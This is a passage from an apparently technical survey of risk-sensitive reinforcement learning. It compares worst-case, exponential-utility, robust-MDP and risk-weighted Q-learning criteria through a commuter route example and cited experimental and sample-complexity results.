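The minimax design's squared torque was 9 per cent higher than the standard design's without added friction and 12 per cent higher with moderate friction, so its typical torque was only about 4 and 6 per cent higher. It was also the only design that kept the robot upright under heavy friction, in a trial that Morimoto and Atkeson stopped after 1,000 steps. With the standard design, the robot fell even sooner than with the hand-tuned servo, probably because the standard design saved torque by relying on details of the model that the friction made false.

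Unlike Heger's criterion, the minimax design penalizes the opponent for each push in proportion to the square of the push's strength, as in the robust-control game behind exponential utility. Ten equal pushes incur ten times the penalty of one, so the controller doesn't have to assume the strongest imaginable push at every step. The penalty also keeps the problem meaningful without an upper limit on the pushes. A smaller penalty makes the design more cautious, and Morimoto and Atkeson chose one that gave a good balance between robustness and energy use.

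These results support a moderate form of worst-case planning, though they come from one simulated robot with one kind of disturbance. The extra torque accounts for only part of the performance lost to caution, because the objective also includes gait and speed.

By keeping the robot upright, the cautious controller also allowed it to collect data. Morimoto and Atkeson used the data to learn a model of the missing friction and then redesigned the controller. Under heavy friction, the new controller reduced the torque cost by about a third, from 17.1 to 11.3.

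### When the safe choice is cheap

The case for planning against the worst outcome is strong when one failure is intolerable and an action that rules it out costs little. Suppose the safe action gives up an amount c of return compared with a risky one that goes well, and the risky one has a probability p of a failure that costs H. The safe action is then better on average whenever

p > c / H

A driver who waits at a closed level crossing loses perhaps two minutes. If a fatal collision counts as a loss of 20 million minutes, or about 38 years, waiting loses less time on average if the chance of a collision from crossing is above one in ten million. The driver only needs to be confident that the chance is above that threshold. Ignoring probability does no harm here because every plausible probability leads to the same choice.

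The values of c and H matter as much as the severity of the failure. In the route example, c is 10 minutes and H is only 90, so the threshold is one in nine. Someone who regards a failure as infinitely bad would want to avoid it however unlikely it is. But if no action rules it out, that person should choose the policy that makes failure least likely, and the worst-case criterion does not select for this.

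García and Fernández consider the minimax criterion and Q̂-learning useful where avoiding risk is imperative. The minimax criterion suits such tasks if some acceptable action is completely safe, as when a driver can wait at a crossing and still get home. But a helicopter that must never crash has to stay on the ground, because any flight could end in a crash. Q̂-learning protects only against failures the agent has already experienced, so a designer who can list the dangers in advance does better to solve the worst-case equation directly.

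## When does exponential-utility caution become excessive?

Unlike the worst-case driver, who always takes the long route, a driver who follows the exponential-utility criterion switches to it only when θ is large enough, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1. Both routes take at least 10 minutes, and this shared time cancels out of the comparison. A delay adds 90 minutes to the short route, and the long route always adds 10, so the driver switches when

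p × [exp(90θ) − 1] = exp(10θ) − 1

where p is the probability of a delay. For p = 0.001 the solution is about θ = 0.079 per minute. In the equivalent game against nature, nature raises the probability of a delay at this θ from 0.1 to 55 per cent. The short route then takes 59 minutes on average, and nature's payment of 39 minutes brings the score down to 20, the same as the long route.

The table shows how quickly the driver's tolerance shrinks. Its last column gives, for each θ, the longest sure delay the driver would accept to avoid a coin toss between no delay and a 60-minute delay.

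| θ per minute | The driver takes the long route if the chance of a delay is above | Sure delay accepted in place of the coin toss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 in 9 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 14 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 137 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 4,700 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 10 million | 57 |

At the switching point of 0.079, the driver would accept a sure delay of 51 minutes to avoid the coin toss. Few commuters are that cautious, so most would stay on the short route under this criterion.

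### A thousand times rarer, twice the θ

If the chance of a delay falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the switching point rises only from 0.079 to 0.170. When the chance p of a delay is small, the switching point is close to log(1/p)/80, so each further thousandfold reduction in p adds about 0.09. At one in a million, a driver with θ just above 0.170 spends, on average, about 19 years of extra driving for each delay avoided.

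Under this criterion, a small increase in the size of a loss can therefore have the same effect as a large increase in its probability. At θ = 0.079, a one-in-a-million trip of 188 minutes affects the score as much as a one-in-a-thousand trip of 100 minutes. For a risk-neutral driver, the rarer trip would have to last about two months to have the same effect.

The driver's choices are more proportionate when delays are common. If the chance of a delay is 5 per cent, the driver switches to the long route at θ = 0.017. The long route then takes 5.5 minutes more on average, or 110 extra minutes for each 90-minute delay avoided. Exponential utility becomes excessively cautious mainly when losses are both rare and large compared with 1/θ.

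### The variance is a poor guide to θ

If the mean-variance approximation held at every θ, the driver would not switch until θ reached 2.45, about 31 times the true value. For a delay with a probability of one in a million, the approximation puts the switch at a θ of about 2,470 instead of 0.170.

At the true switching point, the certain equivalent of the short route is 9.91 minutes above its mean. The variance accounts for only 0.32 minutes of this. The next two terms in the expansion, which measure the skew and the weight of the tail, contribute 0.75 and 1.33 minutes, and later terms account for the rest. Above θ = 0.084 the series diverges, though the certain equivalent is still finite.

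Where the mean-variance approximation holds, a designer can read θ as setting the weight on variance. In *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, Smith and Chapman (2021) argue that outside that range the criterion is harder to interpret, its parameter is harder to set, and the problems it suits are harder to identify. The approximation is exact at every θ if returns are normally distributed, so this is less of a concern when they are close to normal. But designers usually want a cautious criterion because of rare, large losses, which make returns far from normal.

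### Seconds, minutes and weeks

The risk coefficient θ has units, because θ multiplied by the return has to be a pure number. A θ of 0.079 per minute is the same as 4.7 per hour or 0.0013 per second. If a designer picks θ = 0.05 for times in minutes, the driver stays on the short route. If a colleague later records the times in seconds but leaves θ at 0.05, it is now equivalent to 3 per minute, and the driver takes the long route. The change of units would not affect a risk-neutral policy. Programmers often rescale rewards to make neural networks easier to train, and with exponential utility this changes the problem unless they rescale θ to match.

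The length of the task can matter in the same way. Adding independent trips doesn't change the switching point. But suppose the driver has to commit to one route for ten trips, and there is a 0.001 probability that roadworks on the short route delay all ten. The short route then takes 100 minutes in total, or 1,000 with roadworks, and the long route takes 200. Every figure is ten times as large as for one trip, so the driver switches at θ = 0.0079. A driver with θ = 0.05 therefore takes the short route for a single trip but the long route when committing to ten.

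Lasting consequences have this effect in any long task. A fault that reduces reward by 1 per step forever lowers the return by 10 if γ = 0.9 and by 100 if γ = 0.99. For an agent deciding whether to risk such a fault now, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 has the same effect as multiplying θ by ten. A designer who tests θ on short episodes may therefore get a far more cautious agent on long ones.

### When the score becomes infinite

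Suppose the cost is the square of an error w, which is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The probability density of w falls like exp(−w²/(2σ²)), while the weight that the criterion gives to each error grows like exp(θw²). As long as θ is below 1/(2σ²), the density falls faster and the certain equivalent of the cost is

−log(1 − 2θσ²) / (2θ)

With σ² = 1, the average cost is 1. The certain equivalent is 1.39 at θ = 0.25, 3.99 at θ = 0.49, and infinite from θ = 0.5 upwards. (The vehicle controller described earlier had a limit of 1/σ² because its cost was half the square.)

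Beyond the limit, the criterion gives good and bad control the same infinite score. At θ = 1, policies with error variances of 0.6 and 60 both score infinity, although the second has a hundred times the average cost. Some distributions, such as the lognormal commonly used to model travel times, give an infinite score at every θ above zero.

An example from Smith and Chapman shows how low the limit can be. A controller chooses an input u to reduce the cost u² + (w + u)², where w is a random disturbance with mean zero, variance 1 and a longer negative tail. The risk-neutral choice is u = 0. A positive u reduces the variance of the cost, because it offsets large negative disturbances, but raises the average cost. Smith and Chapman plot the best u for weights on variance from 0 to 5. At any weight, the best u stays below 0.25 and raises the average cost by less than 12.5 per cent. A weight of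 5 corresponds to θ = 10 in the approximation, but for the skewed normal distribution they use, the exponential score is infinite for every u once θ exceeds about 0.24, so most of the plotted range has no counterpart under exponential utility.

The criterion stays finite at every θ if the cost of each step is bounded and the number of steps is fixed, as Chapman and Smith (2021) assume in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*. But these limits don't make a large θ sensible. In the squared-error example with σ² = 1 and θ = 1, capping the cost at 100 gives a certain equivalent of about 48, and capping it at 1,000 gives about 497, although the average cost is about 1 either way. The designer's choice of cap determines the score, as it does under the worst-case criterion.

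Even a finite score may be too large for a computer. Standard double-precision arithmetic overflows at about exp(710), which a total of 710 minutes reaches at θ = 1. Smith and Chapman found that adding a constant to make all costs non-negative, a routine mathematical step, narrowed the range of θ their program could handle. The constant does not change which policy is best, but it makes the exponentials larger.

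### Balancing poles of the wrong length

The exponential criterion does better in experiments with moderate risk aversion. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2025, first released in 2022), Noorani, Mavridis and Baras trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, then tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. Training took 2,000 episodes and testing 1,000, and they repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random seeds. They measured both the average reward and the average of the worst tenth of results.

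Their first algorithm updates the policy after each episode. With θ = 0.1, it performed about as well as the risk-neutral version at the training length. The risk-neutral agent's worst results deteriorated quickly as the length changed, while the risk-averse agent stayed stable over a wider range. Their second algorithm updates the policy at every step using a learned value function. It also gave more robust results at θ = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, and the risk-neutral version needed 5,000 training episodes to reach a similar average reward.

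Noorani and colleagues varied θ for the second algorithm from −0.01, which is risk-seeking, to 0.01. They concluded that the exact value hardly mattered if it was positive and close to zero. They report no value at which further caution starts to hurt, but they tested only mild caution. An agent in this task normally earns 1 per step, so with their discount factor of 0.99 no return exceeds 100. At θ = 0.01, a complete failure has at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a perfect run. At θ = 0.1, the factor could be as high as 22,000.

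Risk-seeking agents, whose θ is below zero, also did better than risk-neutral ones in several of these tests. If caution alone explained the results, they should have done worse. Noorani and colleagues suggest that the exponential also makes learning faster and less erratic because it acts much like a baseline, a standard correction that reduces noise in policy updates. Their test with a simulated lunar lander has the same ambiguity. They trained the agents in wind of strength 5 and tested them at 10 and 15. The risk-averse agent learned a nearly optimal policy, the risk-seeking one a poor policy, and the risk-neutral one no useful policy at all. Because the risk-neutral agent failed to learn, the test provides little evidence of how well a competent risk-neutral policy would cope with stronger wind.

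The benefit was smaller on the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up. The agents trained with a first link of length 1.0 and were tested on lengths from 0.7 to 1.3. The risk-averse version of the second algorithm was more robust only to small changes in length. The experiments show that a small positive θ can improve a learned controller without lowering its average reward, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from risk aversion.

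### Deliveries in the wrong places

In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) pushed θ far enough that performance fell. They modified soft actor-critic, a widely used deep-learning algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their values. Their agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid for 200 steps, collecting items and taking them to a fixed target. The reward is −1 for each move and 15 for each delivery. Items appear at random and vanish after ten steps. The researchers trained the agent on one pattern of item locations and tested it on that pattern and eleven others.

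They compared each agent with a simple rule of heading for the most profitable item within reach. They measured robustness as the agent's gain over this rule divided by the gain achieved by a risk-neutral agent trained on the test pattern itself.

| Training method | Share of the achievable gain on unfamiliar patterns |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 20% |
| Risk-sensitive, θ = 2 | 53% |
| Extra reward for random behaviour | up to 60% |
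| At least 40% of training items placed at random | about 60–80% |

Enders and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar patterns improved as θ rose to 2, declined beyond that, and collapsed at still larger values. They attribute the collapse to both excessive risk aversion and unstable learning, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. Above the mildest settings, some random seeds no longer led to a good policy. The published results use the best of three seeds, as judged on the familiar pattern, which partly hides this instability.

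The risk-sensitive agent also earned more than the risk-neutral one on the familiar pattern, except at very large θ. This is possible only if the risk-neutral agent had not found the best policy. Extra reward for random behaviour gave slightly better results than the risk-sensitive method on unfamiliar patterns but worse results on the familiar one. Overall, the risk-sensitive method did better if the familiar pattern counted for at least 37 per cent of the total.

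θ = 2 is less extreme than it looks, because the algorithm applies the exponential only to the agent's own random choice of the next action. If the exponential applied to all of the randomness, missing one delivery, which lowers the return by 15, would multiply the weight of a run by exp(30), or about ten trillion. The exact equation averages exponentials over every possible next state and then takes the logarithm. The algorithm uses one observed next state at a time, so the exponential and the logarithm cancel for the environment's randomness.

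Enders and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased, but report that it works well in practice. Because of this bias, the agent is cautious about what it might do next, much like the agents of Klima and colleagues, but takes an ordinary average over where items might appear. Its caution fades as its behaviour becomes less random. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm is practical, but it doesn't show that θ = 2 would be a reasonable setting for the exponential-utility criterion itself.

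### Choosing θ

Asking the decision maker is the approach closest to Howard and Matheson's theory. If a driver would accept a sure delay of 35 minutes to avoid the coin toss between 0 and 60, then θ is 0.011, and the driver should take the short route unless the chance of a delay is above about 7 per cent. But if the driver would accept a sure delay of 3.5 minutes to avoid a coin toss between 0 and 6, then θ is 0.11, and the driver should take the long route. Both answers are reasonable, but no single exponential utility fits both. The question should therefore involve stakes close to those of the actual decision.

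A designer who distrusts the model can start from the amount of error to guard against. Noorani and colleagues use the game against nature to derive a guarantee. If the divergence between the test conditions and the training conditions is at most ε, then

average return in the test ≥ certain equivalent − ε/θ

A small θ makes the last term large, and a large θ lowers the certain equivalent, so the best value lies in between. Suppose the driver believes that the chance of a delay is 0.1 per cent but wants to allow for 1 per cent. The divergence between these two probabilities is 0.014. At θ = 0.026, the formula gives an upper bound of 10.9 minutes on the short route's average time, which is exactly the average with a 1 per cent chance of delay. The bound rises to 11.6 minutes at θ = 0.01 and to 32.2 minutes at θ = 0.1.

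This gives θ a clear meaning, but only for one kind of loss. A θ of 0.026 multiplies the odds of a 90-minute delay by about ten and the odds of a 270-minute delay by about a thousand, although the driver may have no more reason to distrust the estimate for the longer delay. A designer who has a separate range for each probability would do better to put those ranges directly into an uncertainty set.

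Researchers mostly choose θ by trial and error. Noorani and colleagues recommend a value "as close to zero as possible" that still has an effect, partly to avoid numerical problems. Enders and colleagues identified θ = 2 as the best setting from results on the unfamiliar patterns. A designer would not have those patterns before deployment, and one who did could also train on them.

Smith and Chapman compute policies for several values of the risk-aversion parameter θ, simulate each one and compare the resulting distributions of cost. The designer can then choose a policy by its average cost and its bad outcomes, and θ serves only to generate the candidates.

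## How much must be known about the system?

Choosing θ by simulating candidate policies, as Smith and Chapman do, requires a model of the system, and so does dynamic programming. Under exponential utility, dynamic programming uses every reward and transition probability, while under the worst-case criterion it uses the rewards and a list of the states that can follow each action, without their probabilities. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, observe that most research on exponential utility has assumed known probabilities, which designers of real systems often lack. An agent can instead learn from experience under all three criteria, but the amount of experience it needs varies enormously, and for rare dangers it can be more than anyone could collect.

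### Waiting for the worst

Q̂-learning guards only against outcomes that it has already observed. If a bad outcome has probability p, the number of trials that gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once is

n = log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The driver needs about 3,000 trips on the short route if the delay has a probability of one in a thousand, and about 3 million if it is one in a million.

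The learner can start planning for a long run of bad luck after far less experience than the run's probability suggests. On the road with ten legs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a 10-minute delay, the probability that every leg is delayed on the same trip is 10⁻²⁰. But the learner can build up this worst case from delays on separate trips, without ever seeing all ten together. A delay on the tenth leg lowers its estimate there, the next delay on the ninth leg carries the lower estimate back one leg, and so on to the start. Each of these delays takes 100 trips on average to occur, so the learner is planning for the full 100-minute delay after about 1,000 trips, provided that the driver keeps using the road.

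Still, no fixed number of trials is enough for every system. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove this even for an agent with a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. They compare systems that differ only in the probability q of reaching a bad state. The worst-case value is high if q is zero, but lower by a fixed amount if q is above zero, however small q is. The agent needs about 1/q samples to tell the two cases apart, and q can be arbitrarily small. Q̂-learning converges to the right values, but only in the limit, so nobody can say in advance when it will be close.

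A designer who knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least, say, one in 10,000 can work out how many trials are enough. But that minimum is itself substantial knowledge about the model, because it rules out all rarer transitions.

### A hundred explosions

Geibel and Wysotzki's method also learns from samples, but it needs enough of them to estimate a probability. If the agent estimates the risk by counting errors, it needs 900 runs to get a standard error of 10 per cent of the true risk when that risk is 10 per cent, and about 100,000 runs when it is 0.1 per cent. In both cases, it has to record roughly a hundred errors. That is not possible in a chemical plant that may explode, so the learning normally takes place in a simulator, as it did for the feed tank.

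A simulator is itself a model, because the programmer has to choose how the inflows vary even if the learning agent doesn't use the tank's equations. Small mistakes in that choice matter more as the risk limit gets stricter. Suppose an error occurs whenever a normally distributed disturbance exceeds some threshold, and the simulator's standard deviation is 10 per cent too small. A simulated risk of 10 per cent is then really 12.4 per cent, 0.135 per cent is really 0.35 per cent, and one in a million is really about nine in a million. If the standard deviation is instead 10 per cent too large, a simulated risk of 0.135 per cent is really 0.05 per cent, and the agent gives up return to meet a limit it had already met.

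### Learning the exponentials themselves

Under exponential utility, the learner's difficulty is the logarithm around the average. *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, Borkar's 2002 paper, avoids it for the long-run gain by learning exponentials and taking the logarithm only at the end. Guin, Borkar and Bhatnagar (2025), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation*, give a version of the update for a fixed policy. In terms of rewards, after a step from state i to state j with reward r it is

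V(i) ← V(i) + α [ exp(−θr) V(j) / V(i₀) − V(i) ]

where i₀ is a reference state that the designer picks at the start. The average is now the outermost operation, as in ordinary Q-learning. Without the division by V(i₀), the numbers would grow or shrink like λⁿ, where λ is the eigenvalue that determines the gain. With it, they settle down, V(i₀) approaches λ, and the gain is −(1/θ) log V(i₀). To choose actions as well, the agent stores a number for each state and action and replaces V(j) with the smallest number in state j, because small exponentials go with high returns.

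For the agent that receives 0 or 2 at each step with equal probability, all states have the same value, so the update becomes a running average of exp(−θr). At θ = 1, the agent averages 1 and 0.135 to reach 0.568, then takes the negative logarithm to obtain the gain of 0.57, without being given the probabilities.

In discounted problems, the logarithm appears again at every step. Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms that deal with this. The first keeps a quickly updated average of the exponentials and moves the Q-values slowly towards the logarithm of that average, so the average is nearly right whenever the Q-values are updated. The second stores only the exponentials and updates them directly from single steps. Both converge to the optimum of the recursive criterion, though the second is much harder to analyse. Neuneier and Mihatsch's objection about learning therefore no longer holds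 for either the long-run gain or the recursive discounted criterion.

### Eight trips, or 79,000

These algorithms can be very slow, because a few extreme samples dominate an average of exponentials. At θ = 0.1, a quick trip on the short route contributes exp(1) ≈ 2.7 to the average and a delayed trip exp(10) ≈ 22,000. After a thousand trips, the driver's estimate depends almost entirely on how many delays have occurred:

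| Delays in 1,000 trips | Probability | Average time (minutes) | Estimated certain equivalent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 10.09 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 18% | 10.18 | 38.5 |

The long route takes 20 minutes, so a single recorded delay is enough to switch a driver from the short route to the long one, even though it barely changes the ordinary average. Estimating that average with a standard error of one minute takes 8 trips, while estimating the certain equivalent with the same accuracy takes about 79,000.

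The exponentials can also be too large or too small for a computer to represent. Neural networks often use single-precision numbers, which overflow at about exp(88). Large gains can make the exponential so small that it rounds to zero. In cart-pole balancing, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, so at θ = 1 the exponential for a 200-step run is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single precision rounds to zero. Granados and Pacheco trained a network to predict such exponentials with four settings of the risk coefficient, two risk-averse and two risk-seeking. The predictions and the corrections to the network were almost zero in the risk-averse settings and became enormous in the risk-seeking ones. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

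Their remedy is to let the network output the logarithm. If x is the network's output and y the logarithm of the target, the correction contains the factor

exp(x) [ exp(x) − exp(y) ]

Factoring out the larger of the two exponentials in the bracket leaves a harmless remainder between −1 and 1 and one very large or very small factor. The algorithm rescales this factor by subtracting a constant from its exponent, then clips any values that are still too extreme. With these changes, the algorithm learned to balance the pole with all four settings.

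Granados and Pacheco built the idea into a full algorithm, risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic, and tested it on three simulated robots. Each robot earned reward for speed in either direction, but they added random noise to the reward on one side of the track. The noise averaged zero, so a risk-neutral agent had no reason to avoid it. Over ten random seeds, the new algorithm spent little time in the noisy region and earned returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It outperformed the exponential actor-critic of Noorani and colleagues on all three robots, and on the most complex robot it also outperformed a leading method that penalizes variable rewards.

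These tasks are harder than the cart-pole and lunar lander tasks of earlier work. But a robot could avoid the noise by running the other way, with hardly any loss of return, so the tests can't show whether the algorithm becomes too cautious when safety requires giving up a lot of return. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that the exponential may still cause instability in some settings and that the designer has to tune θ for each task. Clipping may also weaken the effect of the rare bad runs that a risk-averse agent most needs to learn from.

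### How data needs grow with θ and the horizon

Better arithmetic cannot remove the need for data. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in a paper that shares its main title with Neuneier and Mihatsch's, studied an agent that has neither the probabilities nor a simulator. They measured its regret, the total certain equivalent that it loses while learning, in tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. In the hardest tasks, after T steps in all, the regret of any algorithm is at least of the order of

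[ (exp(θH/2) − 1) / θ ] × √(T log T)

At θ = 0.1, lengthening the task from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the first factor by about 150. The certain equivalent is on the same scale as the reward and always lies between 0 and H, so measuring in exponentials does not fully explain this growth.

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, explain why such tasks are hard for a risk-averse agent. The best action fails with a probability of about exp(−θH), slightly less often than the others. A failure can lower the return by nearly H, so the exponential gives it a weight of up to exp(θH). This weight offsets the low probability, so failure affects the score about as much as success does. But at θ = 0.1 and H = 100, the best action fails only about once in 22,000 attempts, and the agent has to see many failures to learn which action fails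 least.

The 2020 algorithms had much weaker guarantees than this lower bound allows. Their analysis let an error grow by a factor of exp(θH) at each of the H steps, or exp(θH²) in total. With θ = 0.1 and H = 100, that is exp(1,000) instead of exp(10). *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) removed the extra factor by tracking errors in the exponentials themselves, as Borkar's algorithm does with values. An error then grows by at most exp(θ) per step, because no single reward exceeds 1.

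For discounted tasks the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Mortensen and Talebi's *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) showed that in the worst case the number of samples needed grows exponentially with this horizon, even with a simulator. Their lower bound contained exp(θ/(1 − γ)), while their algorithm's guarantee contained the square of that. Two papers from 2026 gave guarantees that match the lower bounds in the exponent. Essakine and Vernade did so for tasks of fixed length, and Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi's *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* did so for discounted ones. At θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this reduces the number of samples in the guarantee by a factor of about 22,000.

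The exponential factor hardly matters when caution is mild. At θ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, where one of Noorani and colleagues' algorithms did well, it is only 2.7. Essakine and Vernade also show that the exponent depends on the largest total reward an episode can yield, which may be much smaller than the episode's length. For an agent that earns 1 for reaching a goal after a thousand steps, and nothing otherwise, the factor is exp(θ) rather than exp(1,000θ).

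Mortensen and Talebi's 2026 paper puts exponential utility and the worst case into one family, the optimized certainty equivalents. The decision maker takes a sure amount η out of an uncertain return X and judges what remains by a utility function u:

value of X = max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }

Setting u(t) = (1 − exp(−θt))/θ gives the certainty equivalent of exponential utility. If u is zero for gains and minus infinity for any loss, the decision maker can take out no more than the worst possible return, which gives the worst-case criterion. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also belongs to the family, and its utility is zero for gains and multiplies losses by 1/α.

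Mortensen and Talebi prove that, apart from the ordinary average, a criterion in this family can be learned from a finite number of samples exactly when u is finite everywhere. For CVaR, it is enough for the number of samples to grow as a power of the horizon. For exponential utility, the number grows exponentially, and for the worst case, no finite number is enough. Their results concern criteria that reapply the risk measure at each step, though the impossibility proof also covers risk measures of the whole return.

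### When the probabilities are uncertain

Missing data make it harder to learn the right amount of caution. A designer can also treat the lack of data as a reason for caution, as in the robust Markov decision process. Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui worked out the dynamic programming for this model in 2005.

For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. It might contain every distribution whose probabilities lie within given ranges, or every distribution under which the observed data are reasonably likely. The robust Bellman equation is

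V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

When each transition probability is known only to lie within a range, the worst-case expected value is easy to find. Each successor state first gets its minimum probability, and the remainder goes to the worst successor up to its maximum, then to the next worst, until the total is 1. Repeating this calculation converges as it does for the ordinary Bellman equation, because taking the minimum of several averages is also a non-expansion.

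The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that each state and action can have its own worst-case distribution, regardless of the distributions elsewhere. This makes the problem easy to solve, but the overall worst case can combine distributions that can't all be correct at once.

Suppose a cyclist rides to work and back on a day when the wind blows steadily in one direction along the road. Each leg takes 10 minutes with the wind and 20 against it. The cyclist doesn't know which way the wind is blowing, but the round trip takes 30 minutes in either case. Under rectangularity, the worst case is a headwind both ways, which would take 40 minutes. If the round trip by bus takes 35 minutes, the robust cyclist chooses the bus and loses five minutes under every model that could be true. An uncertainty set that links the two directions would avoid this mistake, but the simple Bellman equation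 would no longer apply.

### Two hundred quick trips

In the route example only one probability is uncertain, so rectangularity does no harm. Suppose the records show 200 trips on the short route without a delay. The 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a delay is the largest p for which such a record would still have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 1.5 per cent. If the driver's uncertainty set contains every probability up to that bound, the worst model gives the short route an average of 11.3 minutes, and the driver takes it. The same calculation for other records gives:

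| Trips on record | Delays | Upper bound on the chance of a delay | Robust average (minutes) | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% | 22.5 | long |
| 26 | 0 | 10.9% | 19.8 | short |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | 11.3 | short |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 10.2 | short |

The driver takes the long route with fewer than 26 trips on record and the short route with more. If one of those trips was delayed, 41 trips are enough for the driver to choose the short route again. A driver who instead guards against the worst single trip, and knows that a delay is possible, takes the long route in every row of the table.

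But a robust driver with no records must allow for a delay on every trip, so the short route scores 100 minutes and the driver takes the long one. Trips on the long route give no information about the short one, so this driver never becomes less cautious either. Data on the first 26 trips must come from other drivers' records, a simulator or deliberate exploration.

Larger systems also need more data for each action. If a model has 1,000 uncertain probabilities and each bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, about 50 bounds will be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all of them at once, the designer can set the confidence for each at 99.995 per cent. The upper bound after 200 quick trips then rises from 1.5 to 4.8 per cent, and the driver needs 85 trips instead of 26 before taking the short route.

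A designer can combine this caution with risk aversion. At θ = 0.05, the driver takes the long route if the chance of a delay is above about 0.73 per cent. A driver who applies this rule to the upper bound on that chance needs 410 quick trips before taking the short route. With enough data, the extra caution disappears, leaving only the risk aversion the designer chose.

### A delay that the model leaves out

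The simplest way to build a model from data is to use the observed frequencies as probabilities. The algorithm that Bahrami and colleagues analyse uses this method, called a plug-in estimate. After 200 trips without a delay, the estimated chance of a delay is zero. In this model the short route always takes 10 minutes, so the driver chooses it under the worst-case criterion, under exponential utility with any θ, and under any limit on the probability of an error. If the true chance of a delay is 0.1 per cent, 200 trips will pass without one 82 per cent of the time. The guarantee of Bahrami and colleagues avoids this problem only because it requires enough samples for the rare failures that matter to appear in the frequencies.

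An uncertainty set protects the driver from this mistake, but not from outcomes the designer left out, such as a landslide that closes the road for a day. The designer must also assume that future trips resemble past ones, but two hundred quick trips in summer provide little evidence about January.

A wrong model can make the driver either too bold or too cautious, depending on the criterion and the direction of the error. Suppose the true chance of a delay is 0.1 per cent, and the driver relies on a model that gives some other figure:

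| Criterion | Model says 0 | Model says 0.1% (correct) | Model says 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | short | short | short |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.05 | short | short | long |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.1 | short | long | long |
| Worst case | short | long | long |
| Error-state risk of at most 0.5% | short | short | long |
| Error-state risk of at most 0.05% | short | long | long |

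The risk-neutral driver makes the same choice with all three models, and would change routes only if the figure were above 11 per cent. Every cautious criterion in the table fails with at least one of the two wrong models. At θ = 0.05, or with a limit of 0.5 per cent, the driver takes a needless detour when the model overstates the danger. At θ = 0.1, with a limit of 0.05 per cent, or under the worst-case criterion, a model that omits the delay leads the driver to run a risk that the criterion was meant to rule out.

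## What makes these criteria less restrictive, and at what cost?

A driver who plans for the worst case avoids the short route no matter how rare delays on it are. Most less restrictive criteria take into account how likely a delay is, and the rest limit how much the driver assumes can go wrong at once. In both cases, the driver accepts some risk that the worst-case criterion would have ruled out.

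### Weighting good and bad surprises

Neuneier and Mihatsch changed one line of Q-learning. After each step, the agent compares the result with its expectation:

d = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Ordinary Q-learning changes its value estimate by αd, where α is the learning rate and d is the temporal-difference error. The risk-sensitive version changes it by α(1 − κ)d when d is positive and by α(1 + κ)d when d is negative, with κ between −1 and 1. Setting κ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. As κ approaches 1, positive errors have almost no effect on the estimate, and the agent's policy approaches the worst-case one. A negative κ makes the agent risk-seeking.

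The estimate settles where the weighted surprises balance. If the short route is worth x minutes, that happens when

0.999 (1 − κ)(x − 10) = 0.001 (1 + κ)(100 − x)

The solution is an ordinary average in which the odds of a delay are (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) times their true value:

| κ | Factor on the odds of a delay | Value of the short route (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10.3 |
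| 0.9 | 19 | 11.7 |
| 0.984 | 124 | 19.9 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 24.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 70.0 |

The driver switches to the long route at a κ of about 0.984, where the factor is about 125. If the delay has a probability of one in a million, the driver switches at 0.999984, where the factor is about 125,000. The factor therefore has to be a thousand times larger when the delay is a thousand times rarer, whereas θ in the exponential-utility criterion only had to double. Shen and colleagues (2014), in a paper also called *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect more generally, explaining that applying a utility function to the surprises distorts the transition probabilities as well as the rewards.

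Unlike θ, κ has no units, so the same value works whether times are recorded in seconds or minutes. It is still awkward to set because every value from 0 to 0.98 keeps this driver on the short route.

The method also recovers from a faulty reading, which Q̂-learning never does. With κ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the clock error that turned 20 minutes into 200 lowers the estimate to −54. It then takes 352 correct readings to bring the estimate back to within a minute of the true value, compared with 28 for Q-learning.

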